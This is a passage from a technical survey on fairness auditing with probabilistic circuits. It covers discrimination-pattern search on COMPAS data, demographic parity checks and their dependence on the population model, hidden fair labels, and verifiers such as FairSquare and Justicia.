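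The 2020 paper tested expected predictions on the same insurance data. When features were deleted only after training, a forest of five XGBoost trees made smaller errors with expected predictions than with XGBoost's default branches or median imputation. This comparison put XGBoost's defaults at a disadvantage, because without missing values in the training data, XGBoost always sends missing values down the first branch. When the training data also had missing values, expected predictions and XGBoost's defaults performed about equally well until 40% of the values were missing. Adjusting the leaf values to minimise the expected error beat both. These are preliminary results from one small data set.

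In these tests, features were missing completely at random, but people who skip a question often have a reason. A smoker may leave the smoking question blank to avoid a higher premium. The paper cites a result that expected predictions are consistent if the gaps are random or depend only on the answers given, and if the predictor is optimal and learned from complete data. The smoker's blank meets neither condition on gaps. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) avoids the problem in a narrower case, where the known answers already determine the tree's output. The prediction is then the same as it would be with complete answers, whatever the reason for the gaps, and no model of the population is needed.

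### Other predictors

*Tractable Computation of Expected Kernels* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) later extended exact averages to support vector regression, which predicts from a new case's similarity to stored training cases. The method represents the similarity function as a circuit too, and the computation required grows with the product of three circuit sizes.

*Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz, 2025) builds a predictor for physical simulations that is itself a circuit, with polynomials at its input nodes. It handles thousands of inputs, predicts about as well as a standard neural network, and gives exact means, variances and conditional means in simple passes through the circuit. But it assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often reasonable for the uncertain settings of a simulation but a poor fit for data about people. For example, assuming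 independence would change the loan formula's gap from 2.97 to 2.00.

Much of the recent work concerns Shapley values, which divide a predictor's output for one person among that person's features. For each feature, the method compares the average output with and without that feature known, for every possible set of other known features. With 30 features, each one requires 2^29 comparisons, or about 540 million. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is generally feasible only for models with exploitable structure, such as trees, linear models, and some kernel methods and graph networks.

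*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) adds tensor networks, which represent a large table of numbers as a product of many small ones, and also studies binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for binarized networks takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is bounded, but with unbounded width it remains hard even for a small fixed number of layers. For models of sequences, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for weighted automata, which score a sequence while moving between a limited number of states.

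An auditor should check which average such a tool computes. Marzouk and colleagues use the marginal version, which draws the unknown features from the whole population regardless of what is known about the person. For an applicant whose income is missing, this gives limits of 11 and 13 and the gap of 2.00. The conditional version uses the expected prediction defined above and gives a gap of 2.97. It needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown and approximates it with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pre-trained on tables of data.

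## Searching a recidivism model for discrimination against partly described people

The insurance audit compared average predictions between groups, which could not show whether the predictor used gender. A more direct test measures how much the model's output for a partly described person changes when that person discloses a sensitive fact, such as race or sex. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test for naive Bayes classifiers. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) extended it to circuits and tried it on criminal records and census data.

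### The discrimination score

Let d be the favourable decision, x the sensitive facts that a person discloses, and y whatever the model already knows about that person. The discrimination score is

Δ(x, y) = |P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)|

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold δ, x and y together form a discrimination pattern. A model with no discrimination patterns is δ-fair. The set of known facts y can be empty, and it can include other sensitive attributes. For example, x might be a person's race while y includes their sex.

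In the loan circuit, G is the only sensitive attribute and I the only ordinary feature, which makes six possible patterns:

| Newly disclosed | Already known | Approval before | Approval after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G=1 | nothing | 0.620 | 0.474 | 0.146 |
| G=0 | nothing | 0.620 | 0.744 | 0.124 |
| G=1 | I=1 | 0.760 | 0.642 | 0.118 |
| G=0 | I=1 | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.072 |
| G=1 | I=0 | 0.410 | 0.309 | 0.101 |
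| G=0 | I=0 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.140 |

At δ = 0.1, five of the six are discrimination patterns. The exception is an applicant with a steady income who discloses being in group 0. The score treats gains and losses alike, so it flags group 0's advantage as well as group 1's disadvantage.

The first two rows compare each group with the whole population, which is close to a test of demographic parity. The last four rows test a simple form of individual fairness, since they hold everything except the group fixed. With more features there are many descriptions between these two extremes, and a model can pass at both extremes and fail in between. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues show this with a naive Bayes classifier that approves 20% of people and has one sensitive feature, X, and two ordinary ones:

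| | P(X=1) | P(Y1=1) | P(Y2=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved people | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Refused people | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With nothing else known, the highest score is 0.109. With both ordinary features known, it is 0.172 (the paper gives 0.167, but 0.172 follows from its own probabilities). The model passes both checks at δ = 0.2. But if someone has Y1=1 and leaves Y2 blank, disclosing X=0 lowers the probability of approval from 0.636 to 0.412, a score of 0.225.

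This happens because a new fact moves a probability most when that probability is somewhere in the middle. In this model, disclosing X=0 has its largest effect when the probability beforehand is about 0.61. Knowing only Y1=1 gives almost exactly that probability, and also learning Y2 moves it to 0.82 or 0.33.

### How many patterns there are to check

Each score needs two conditional queries, so a circuit computes it exactly in a few passes. The difficulty is the number of scores. If all features are yes-or-no, an ordinary feature can be 0, 1 or blank. A sensitive feature has five possibilities, because each of its two values can be either already known or newly disclosed. With s sensitive and n ordinary features, the number of possible patterns is

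5^s × 3^n − 3^(s+n)

where the second term removes the descriptions that disclose nothing. For the loan circuit this gives 15 − 9 = 6. For the criminal records that Selvam and colleagues used, with four sensitive features and three ordinary ones, it gives 14,688. For their census data on adults, with nine ordinary features, it gives 10.7 million. These agree with the rounded counts of 15,000 and 11 million in Choi (2022), *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. Every further ordinary feature triples the number.

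### Skipping branches that cannot contain a pattern

Selvam and colleagues use branch and bound, a standard way to search a large set without visiting all of it. The search starts from a blank description and adds one fact at a time. At each step it picks a feature and tries each of its values as an already known fact. If the feature is sensitive, it also tries each value as a newly disclosed fact. It records any description whose score exceeds δ. It also opens a branch in which the feature stays blank, so every possible pattern lies on some branch. If the search finishes without recording any descriptions, the model is δ-fair.

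Before it follows a branch, the algorithm computes an upper bound on the score of every description further along it. If the bound is no higher than δ, nothing on the branch can be a pattern and the search skips all of it. Writing u for the facts that could still be added, the bound is the larger of these two differences:

- highest P(d | x, y, u) − lowest P(d | y, u)
- highest P(d | y, u) − lowest P(d | x, y, u)

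Two lemmas make it manageable to find these highest and lowest values, which could otherwise require another exponential search. The first is that only complete descriptions matter. The output with a feature left blank is a weighted average of the outputs for each of its values, so some value gives an output at least as high and some value gives one at least as low.

The second lemma replaces the probability with a ratio. By Bayes' rule,

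P(d | x, u) = 1 / (1 + [P(x, u | not d) × P(not d)] / [P(x, u | d) × P(d)])

The overall approval rate is fixed, so the u that gives the highest P(d | x, u) also gives the highest ratio P(x, u | d) / P(x, u | not d). In the loan circuit, the ratio for group 1 is 1.10 with a steady income and 0.27 without one. Steady income therefore gives the higher approval rate (0.642 against 0.309 in the table).

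The numerator and the denominator of this ratio are two distributions, one of approved people and one of refused people. If the circuit's root is a sum node that splits on the decision, its two children are circuits for exactly these distributions. The algorithm then visits pairs of nodes, one from each circuit:

- A pair of input nodes returns 1 if the two agree with each other and with the known facts, and 0 otherwise.
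- A pair of product nodes multiplies the results for their matching children.
- A pair of sum nodes takes every pairing of their children, multiplies the result for each by the first child's weight divided by the second's, and returns the highest.

The product rule works only if both circuits divide their variables in the same way. Selvam and colleagues call this property compatibility, and a shared vtree guarantees it. The sum rule needs determinism, as the search for the most probable completion did. The running time grows at most with the square of the circuit's size. The loan circuit meets neither of the extra conditions, because its root mixes two overlapping kinds of applicant and doesn't split on the decision. An auditor could still score all its patterns one by one, but would need a different circuit to use this bound.

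The published algorithm has a gap that matters for certification. If a description never occurs among refused people, its ratio is infinite and approval is certain, but the algorithm sets undefined ratios to 0. When it looks for the lowest ratio, it also skips zeros, which are the cases where refusal is certain. Either can make the bound too low, so the search could skip a branch that contains a pattern. Before relying on a certificate, an auditor should check that both circuits give every description a non-zero probability.

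### Why the bound for circuits is looser

The older search, for naive Bayes classifiers, has a much tighter bound. In a naive Bayes model, the effect of disclosing x depends on everything else only through the probability of approval beforehand, so Choi, Farnadi and colleagues could find the worst case with a formula. For the three-feature classifier above, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.2252 for disclosing X=0, and the worst actual pattern scores 0.2246.

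That classifier is also a small circuit with the required structure, so the general bound applies to it. At the same point in the search, the general bound is 0.81. This is the highest approval probability without X (0.82, for Y1=1 and Y2=1) minus the lowest approval probability with X=0 (0.01, for Y1=0 and Y2=0). No single person fits both descriptions. A bound of 0.81 excludes nothing at any threshold an auditor would choose.

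The experiments show the same difference. The search for the single highest-scoring pattern visited 0.8% of the possible patterns for a naive Bayes model of the criminal records, and 0.02% for a naive Bayes model of the census data. For circuits learned from the same two data sets, it visited about 37% and 76%, respectively.

### Summaries of long lists

A court or a bank can do little with a list of a thousand patterns. Selvam and colleagues define three kinds of pattern that can replace a longer list. In their terms, an "extension" of a description adds one or more facts to it, and a "contraction" removes some.

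A pattern is minimal if all its extensions are patterns and none of its contractions are. In the loan circuit at δ = 0.1, disclosing G=1 with nothing else known is a minimal pattern, because the score stays above 0.1 whatever the applicant then reports about income. It is the only minimal pattern, and it represents three of the five patterns.

An incomplete description is a maximal pattern if it is a pattern and none of its extensions are. The loan circuit has no maximal patterns at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.12, disclosing G=1 with nothing else known becomes maximal, because its score is 0.146 but the scores with income known are 0.118 and 0.101. A bank could remove this pattern by asking every applicant about income.

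A pattern's probability is the share of the population it describes. A pattern is Pareto optimal if no other pattern beats it on both score and probability. In the loan circuit at δ = 0.1, the Pareto optimal patterns are the two that specify only the applicant's group. The pattern for group 0 covers 54% of applicants, and the one for group 1 covers 46% and has the highest score.

A pattern's probability matters because the highest discrimination scores often belong to tiny groups. In the naive Bayes model of the criminal records, the top score was 0.42, for white, married women over 30 who were on probation and in pretrial proceedings. They made up 0.02% of the population, or about 10 of the 48,834 records. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by a divergence score, which measures how much the model's distribution would have to change for the pattern's discrimination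 score to fall below the threshold. The top pattern by divergence, married people over 30 with nothing else known, had a discrimination score of only 0.19 but covered 3.33% of the population.

### Results on the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of its use, which have become a standard data set for research on fairness. Selvam and colleagues learned their own circuits from these records, so their results describe those circuits and not COMPAS.

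They first examined whether a model that passes the usual group tests can still have patterns. They applied a data repair method that changes the ordinary features so that they reveal less about the sensitive ones, at several strengths, and learned a circuit from each version:

| Repair strength | Demographic parity gap | Patterns above 0.05 | Patterns above 0.1 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
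| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 894 | 74 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

Every repaired model also had a gap of 0.000 on equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups. Repair removed most of the patterns, but hundreds scoring above 0.05 remained even where the parity gap was below 0.02. Stronger repair did not reliably lower the top score, which was higher for the model repaired at 0.95 than for the one at 0.5, although the parity gap at 0.95 was less than a third as large.

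A separate circuit, learned from the same records, shows how far the summaries go:

| Threshold | All patterns | Maximal | Minimal | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,445 | 170 | 103 | |
| 0.05 | 2,338 | 74 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 1,164 | 0 | 1 | 28 |

The paper also gives the middle total as 2,388. The only minimal pattern at 0.1 describes a person with a low-to-medium supervision level who discloses being unmarried. Selvam and colleagues count 512 of the 1,164 patterns as extensions of it. If all seven features are yes-or-no, as the total of 15,000 possible patterns suggests, the definition implies 1,124 extensions, nearly all of the 1,164.

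None of the 74 maximal patterns at 0.05 includes the supervision level. If it were also known, whatever it was, disclosure would no longer shift the output by more than 0.05 in any of those cases. Someone could act on this result by making sure that the model always receives that feature.

### How much the search saves

Selvam and colleagues compared their search with plain enumeration on the COMPAS records and on two data sets for predicting income, called Income and Adult. The speedups below are for finding the single top pattern, measured by the share of possible patterns that the search visited:

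| Data set | Records | Possible patterns | Circuit nodes | Speedup, by discrimination score | Speedup, by divergence score (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 48,834 | 15,000 | 89 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| Income | 195,665 | 11,000 | 119 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 11 million | 291 | 1.32 | 24.20 |

On COMPAS, the search visited 37% of the patterns but took 61% as long as enumeration (24.4 seconds compared with 40.2), because computing the bounds also takes time.

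These are small problems. Enumeration on COMPAS took about 2.7 milliseconds per pattern. At that speed, the Adult data would take about eight hours, probably longer because the circuit is three times as large. A credit data set from the naive Bayes experiments, with four sensitive and 16 ordinary features, has 23 billion possible patterns and would take two years. A speedup of 1.3 makes little difference at that scale. Choi's thesis cites the "intractability of an exact search" and proposes approximate methods as the next step.

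### Exact search and sampling under a time limit

The approximate method in the published paper is a guided form of sampling. It also begins with a blank description, scores every description that adds one fact, and records those that score above δ. It then picks one of them at random, favoring higher scores, and continues until the description is complete before starting again. A refined version keeps track of which paths led to high scores and follows them more closely towards the end of each run. Each step takes only a few passes through the circuit and uses no bounds, so the circuit doesn't need the extra structure.

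Selvam and colleagues gave both methods the same time:

| Data set | Time limit | Patterns above 0.05, exact | Patterns above 0.05, sampling | Highest score, exact | Highest score, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 s | 347 | 751 | 0.2236 | 0.2230 |
| Income | 5 s | 209 | 1,090 | 0.1076 | 0.1658 |
| Adult | 600 s | 37,167 | 113,763 | 0.6725 | 0.6871 |

Sampling found two to five times as many patterns as the exact search. Its top scores were higher on Income and Adult, while the exact search was very slightly ahead on COMPAS. The quick COMPAS run gave a good summary, since 27 of its 30 Pareto optimal patterns were among the true 38. Both methods report exact scores, which the circuit computes by the same query, so they differ only in which descriptions they visit.

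The Income row shows the danger of stopping an exact search early. With δ = 0.11 and a five-second limit, the search would have found nothing above the threshold, although the model had a pattern with a score of 0.166. An exact search proves that a model is δ-fair only if it finishes. An unfinished search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of fairness than a sampling run that finds nothing, because the sampler is biased toward high-scoring patterns.

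An unfinished search could still give a guarantee if it reported the highest bound among the branches it had not explored. No score can exceed the larger of that bound and the highest score found so far. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a similar verifier for group fairness, with lower and upper bounds that tighten as it runs. The bound for circuits is loose, however, so this guarantee would often be too weak to be useful. It makes sense for auditors to sample first, since one pattern above δ shows that the model is not δ-fair, and to run the full search only if sampling finds none.

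### Removing the patterns

Choi, Farnadi and colleagues also used their search to train fair classifiers. They fit a naive Bayes model, search for the worst pattern, add a constraint that forbids it, and refit, repeating until the search finds no more patterns. On COMPAS at δ = 0.1, three constraints removed all 2,695 patterns, because each constraint changes probabilities that many patterns share. Accuracy fell from 0.880 to 0.879 on COMPAS and rose from 0.811 to 0.827 on the Adult data.

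Selvam and colleagues left the same step for circuits to future work. Jojic (2025) attempts it in *Targeted Removal of Unwanted Biases in Probabilistic Circuits*, a student poster from Arizona State University mentored by Choi. The method learns a circuit from the COMPAS records, finds high-scoring patterns, adds a penalty for them to the training objective, and repeats until the highest score it finds falls below a threshold. This guarantees that no pattern scores above the threshold only if the last search was exhaustive.

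According to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), a tool called Fairify either proves that a neural network treats similar individuals alike or returns a counterexample. Neural networks are much more common than probabilistic circuits, but Fairify checks only fully described people, so it would miss a case like the one with Y2 left blank.

### One notion of fairness among many

The main objection to δ-fairness is that it captures only one of many meanings of fairness. Selvam and colleagues accept this, describing their method as a tool for "one specific notion out of many" and leaving domain experts and developers to interpret the patterns. That is reasonable for a search tool, but it makes "certified fair" a much narrower claim than it sounds. Choi's thesis adds that some technical definitions of fairness may conflict with discrimination law, and that populations differ between counties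 and states, so the same test can give different results in different places.

The number of patterns depends partly on the auditor's choices. The sensitive attributes in the COMPAS experiments include age and marital status as well as race and sex, and the only minimal pattern at a threshold of 0.1 concerns marital status. An auditor who thinks a court may consider age would get a shorter list. The score also measures shifts in probability, while many decisions depend on a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a shift from 0.52 to 0.48 scores 0.04 and reverses the decision, while a shift from 0.95 to 0.65 scores 0.30 and leaves the decision unchanged. Selvam and colleagues offer a relative score as an alternative, because a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 may be worse than one from 0.8 to 0.7. The same search works with the relative score.

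Jojic points out that the score misses cases where an ordinary feature is a proxy for the sensitive one. If the known facts already reveal a person's group, disclosing it changes nothing and the score is near zero. An exhaustive search partly makes up for this because it also scores descriptions that leave out the proxy, but those scores can still fall below the threshold. Suppose the bank approved 76% of applicants with a steady income and 41% of the others, regardless of group. All four scores with income known would be zero, and the other two would be 0.037 and 0.031. The model would be δ-fair at 0.1, although it would approve group 1 about 7 percentage points less often than group 0.

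This score is also distorted when people leave a question blank for a reason, like the smoker on an insurance form. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, notes that members of a minority may be less likely to disclose their group. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 leave the loan form's group question blank. Group 1 would then make up 63% of the people who leave it blank, and the approval rate for everyone who leaves it blank would be 0.574 instead of the circuit's 0.620. Measured against 0.574, the shift for disclosing G=1 falls from 0.146 to 0.100, and the shift for disclosing G=0 rises from 0.124 to 0.170.

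## Group parity checks and the population they assume

A model can pass the search for discrimination patterns and still approve one group several percentage points less often than another. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, tests for such a gap directly. A predictor f satisfies it for a population p if

average of f(x) over people in group 1 = average of f(x) over people in group 0

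where the people come from p. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two averages, as in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025). Disparate impact is the ratio of the two selection rates, the lower over the higher.

On the loan circuit, two conditional queries give the approval rates, one for each group. The rates are 0.474 for group 1 and 0.744 for group 0, so the gap is 0.27 and the ratio is 0.64. For a separate predictor, such as the insurance cost model, each group's average is the expected prediction for a person when only their group is known.

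According to *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), the ratio was inspired by a recommendation of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose rule of thumb treats a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that parity is also equivalent to a measure recommended by some legal frameworks, which compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Group 1 makes up 46% of the bank's applicants and 35% of those it approves.

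A predictor can fail a group parity check without using group membership as an input. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) gives the example of a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income. Both depend on age, and the tree accepts 72% of people under 40 and 18% of people over 40.

The test can also miss a gap when f is a probability and the bank applies a cutoff to it. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.55, while half of group 0 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.55, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the bank approves all of group 1 and only half of group 0. The auditor should therefore compare the groups' approval rates instead of their average scores.

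### A false certificate

Both averages depend on p. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, show how a wrong p can hide a gap. Their classifier scores people on one feature, X, and their group, S:

| Group | Feature | Score | True share of the group | Share under the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S=1 | X=1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
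| S=1 | X=0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| S=0 | X=1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| S=0 | X=0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the true population, group 1 averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and group 0 averages 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.52. Under the wrong model, X is uniform and independent of the group, so both averages are 0.55. An auditor who used this model would certify the classifier as fair, even with correct arithmetic.

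Most of the error comes from ignoring the link between X and the group. If the two groups are equally large, 55% of all people have X=1. A model that uses this correct overall figure for both groups gives averages of 0.575 and 0.565, which shrinks the gap from 0.13 to 0.01.

The same thing happens with real data. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested their verification tool, FairSquare, on 13 small programs that predict whether a person has a high income. They learned 11 from census records and made the other two by adjusting two of the 11 in women's favour. They also inferred three population models from the same records. In one, all features were independent. The other two were Bayesian networks, which can represent dependencies, and one of these also had a constraint linking two variables. A program counted as fair if women's rate of high-income predictions was more than 0.85 times men's.

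With independent features, FairSquare proved 11 of the 13 programs fair and ran out of time on the other two. With the plain Bayesian network, it proved 6 of those 11 unfair. None of the decision trees uses sex as an input, and Albarghouthi and colleagues call the independent model a trivial case, because a program that doesn't use group membership can't treat the groups differently if their other features don't differ. A parity certificate based on independent features is therefore uninformative for such a program.

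An auditor who has records and can run the predictor on them can check the gap in approval rates directly. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the observed gap is at most about 0.022, so a gap of 0.13 would be obvious. Exact queries are more useful when the records are incomplete, when their owner can't share them, or when the population of interest differs from the one in the records. In those cases the auditor has to rely on the population model.

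### A hidden fair label

Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck conclude that a parity guarantee is only as good as the model's fit to the data. They use a circuit because it can fit complex data and still answer the queries exactly. They also address possible bias in the recorded decisions. Courts, for example, use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, although the two differ.

Their model adds a hidden variable F, the decision that a person would have received without discrimination. The recorded decision D is a distorted copy of it. Two assumptions tie F to the data:

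- F is independent of the group S, so decisions based on F satisfy demographic parity within the model.
- D is independent of the features X once F and S are known, so whatever distorted the decision depended only on the fair label and the group.

The top of the circuit encodes both assumptions. The root is a sum node with four children, one for each combination of F and S. Each child multiplies a part over D by a part over X, which makes D and X independent given F and S. Each child's weight is the product of the probabilities of its F and S values, which makes F and S independent. If P(S=1) is 0.3 and P(F=1) is 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35. The parts over X can have any structure that the data support.

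F is unobserved, so the weights come from expectation maximisation. For each record, an upward and a downward pass through the circuit give the probability that F is 1, and the record counts fractionally towards both values. The new weights are the normalised counts, and the procedure repeats until the fit stops improving.

The assumption about D and X connects F to the data. Without it, the four parts could represent any distribution of S, X and D, whatever values F took. The learner could set F to 1 for everyone and fit the records just as well.

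A simpler way to get parity is to drop F and force D itself to be independent of S. The hidden-label model can fit the training data at least as well, because setting F equal to D reproduces the simpler model. Unlike the simpler model, it can also represent records in which approval rates differ between groups.

### How well the circuit fits

To test whether the method recovers a fair label, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck generated data from random circuits that satisfy their assumptions. Half of the people had F=1 in both groups, and the recorded decision favoured the majority:

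| | Minority (S=1) | Majority (S=0) |
|---|---|---|
| P(D=1) if F=1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| P(D=1) if F=0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recorded approval rates are therefore 0.45 and 0.65. The learned circuit was about 0.17 more accurate at predicting the fair labels than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. It also fitted the data best. With 10 features, its average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a test record, where higher is better) was −7.022, compared with −7.059 for the circuit with forced parity and −6.975 for the true distribution.

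This result depended on the starting values for learning. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck started with F equal to D, reasoning that the fair label should stay as close to the record as parity allows. With random starting values, some runs swapped the two values of F for the majority group only, which would reverse the majority's decisions. Yet the average log-likelihood with random starts was almost the same, at −7.024. Because exactly half of each group has F=1, swapping the labels in one group changes nothing about the recorded data.

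The tests on real data used ethnicity as the group for the COMPAS records, and sex for the Adult income data and a German credit data set. The two naive Bayes models come from earlier work on fair classification.

| Data (records) | Model | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | Parity gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (60,843) | Circuit, hidden label | −3.919 | 0.881 | 0.009 |
| | Circuit, forced parity | −3.922 | 0.877 | 0.024 |
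| | Naive Bayes, hidden label | −4.210 | 0.881 | 0.036 |
| | Naive Bayes, no hidden label | −4.228 | 0.879 | 0.057 |
| Adult (32,561) | Circuit, hidden label | −5.962 | 0.822 | 0.028 |
| | Circuit, forced parity | −5.980 | 0.831 | 0.084 |
| | Naive Bayes, hidden label | −6.515 | 0.634 | 0.132 |
| | Naive Bayes, no hidden label | −6.764 | 0.823 | 0.205 |
| German (1,000) | Circuit, hidden label | −11.422 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
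| | Circuit, forced parity | −11.454 | 0.680 | 0.050 |
| | Naive Bayes, hidden label | −11.999 | 0.499 | 0.081 |
| | Naive Bayes, no hidden label | −12.207 | 0.683 | 0.064 |

All four models are designed to give parity, but none has a parity gap of zero on the test records. On COMPAS and Adult, the gap grows steadily as the fit gets worse, which supports the claim that a parity guarantee from a poorly fitting model means little. The German data set is too small to show a pattern.

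Most of the improvement in fit comes from using a circuit instead of naive Bayes, and very little from the hidden label. On COMPAS, the circuit with a hidden label gives a typical record 34% more probability than the naive Bayes model with a hidden label, but only 0.3% more than the circuit with forced parity. On the German data, the difference between the two circuits is not statistically significant. The table in the version published by AAAI gives the opposite impression because it swaps the columns for the forced-parity circuit and the hidden-label naive Bayes model, contradicting the paper's text.

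The accuracies measure how closely the fair label matches the recorded label, not whether the fair label is correct. Ordinary classifiers trained with fairness constraints were also competitive. On Adult, three of them had smaller gaps than the circuit, between 0.007 and 0.019, with accuracies between 0.786 and 0.821.

### Does a fair label exist?

The synthetic test shows that the method can work if a fair label independent of the group exists. Real records usually aren't enough to determine whether such a label exists.

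The loan circuit shows why. Its approval rates are 0.474 and 0.744, and it has one ordinary feature, income. Both of the following hidden-label models reproduce its distribution of group, income and decision exactly:

| | Half of each group deserves approval | 70% of each group deserves approval |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving people in group 1 whom the bank refused | 5% | 32% |
| Undeserving people in group 0 whom the bank approved | 49% | 15% |
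| Chance that someone in group 1 with a steady income deserves approval | 0.68 | 0.95 |

In one model, the bank was mostly too generous to group 0, and in the other it was mostly too harsh on group 1. Both fit the data equally well, as does every model with a share between 50% and 70%. The data also fit a third explanation, that the recorded decisions were right and the groups differ. Features that predict the recorded decision more sharply narrow the range of shares that fit. If income completely determined the decision, no hidden label independent of the group could reproduce the unequal approval rates, and the data would count against the assumption of independence.

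On the real data, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck compare the hidden-label circuit's likelihood only with those of other models that impose parity. The comparison shows that a hidden label is a slightly better way to impose parity than forcing it on the record. It doesn't show that the records contain a distorted fair label, because a circuit without the parity constraint could fit any training set at least as well.

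The circuit learned large distortions. On Adult, it estimates that about 60% of the women whose fair label is high have a low recorded income. The recorded label there is whether a person earns more than $50,000, a fact about pay rather than somebody's decision, so the fair label would have to mean something like what the person would earn in a fair society. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the whole difference in pay between men and women has a reason to accept the assumption, but if part of the difference has other causes, the circuit overstates the bias. The auditor has to defend the assumption with evidence from outside the data set.

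### Other verifiers

Several other tools compute group fairness against a distribution, and they differ in the predictors and populations they accept.

FairSquare takes the code of the decision program and a second program that generates people. It turns both into one logical formula, whose solutions form a region in the space of the generator's random draws. The probability of, say, hiring a woman is the probability of landing in that region. Regions with slanted edges are hard to integrate over, but the probability of a box is just a product of one-dimensional probabilities. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes that don't overlap, and their total probability is a lower bound. Filling the space outside the region the same way and subtracting that total from one gives an upper bound. Once the bounds place the ratio of the groups' hiring rates above or below the threshold, FairSquare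 has proved whether the program passes.

Its answers are never wrong, but it is often slow. It solved 32 of the 39 combinations of program and population within 15 minutes of sampling each. For a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units, the bounds on the ratio were still 0.03 and 674.7 after 15 minutes, even with independent features.

A later tool, VeriFair, samples random people instead, and stops when the chance of a wrong verdict is at most one in 10 billion. This is weaker than a proof in theory, but it makes essentially no difference to the results. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) describes VeriFair and tests it on the same problems. Error in the population model is a much bigger concern for both tools.

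Ghosh and colleagues' tool Justicia requires the classifier to be a logical formula over yes-or-no features. It fixes the group and gives each other feature its own probability of being true. A solver then computes the probability that the formula holds by splitting on one feature at a time and averaging the two branches, weighted by their probabilities. For the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady income or savings", with a probability of 0.5 for each, the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But if the people with savings are exactly the people with a steady income, the true rate is 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues first assume that the features don't depend on the group, then relax this assumption. The tool also handles combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, and has a bound on the error from estimating the probabilities on a limited sample.

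*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) uses a more general method. Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of all the cases in which a logical statement is true. Weighted model integration extends this to continuous variables. It lists the combinations of conditions that make the statement true, integrates the probability density over the region each one defines, and adds up the results.

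Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and one hidden unit, which outputs max(0, x − 0.5). The network approves people when this output is above 0.1, so it approves nobody when the unit is off and everyone with x above 0.6 when it is on. If the density of x is 2x in group 0 and 2(1 − x) in group 1, integrating from 0.6 to 1 gives approval rates of 0.64 and 0.16, and a ratio of 0.25. The same calculation works for a larger network, but each hidden unit can be on or off, so 16 units can produce up to 65,536 on/off combinations.

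The method covers decision trees, forests and networks of such units, and the population can be a learned model, including a probabilistic circuit. Morettin and colleagues tried it on invented income data in which women earned lower hourly wages. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to use hours, experience and wage, but not sex, to predict whether a person earns more than $35,000. As the network's accuracy rose to 0.9, its parity ratio fell sharply.

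The probabilities are exact for the population model, a tree that divides people into blocks of 1,000 to 2,000 training records and treats the density within each block as constant. With 10,000 records, the tree has at most ten blocks. A finer tree could give a different ratio.

Exact integration is also slow. Counting the regions is #P-hard, and computing each region's volume is also hard when there are many variables. In a separate robustness test on a network with three inputs and 96 hidden units, queries in the hardest group took 84 minutes each on average, or 46 minutes when the program could stop early.

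| Method | Predictor | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit queries | Circuit with a matching vtree, or a decision tree | Smooth and decomposable circuit | Exact, in polynomial time |
| FairSquare | Small program, including trees and tiny networks | Program that generates people | Proof, or bounds if time runs out |
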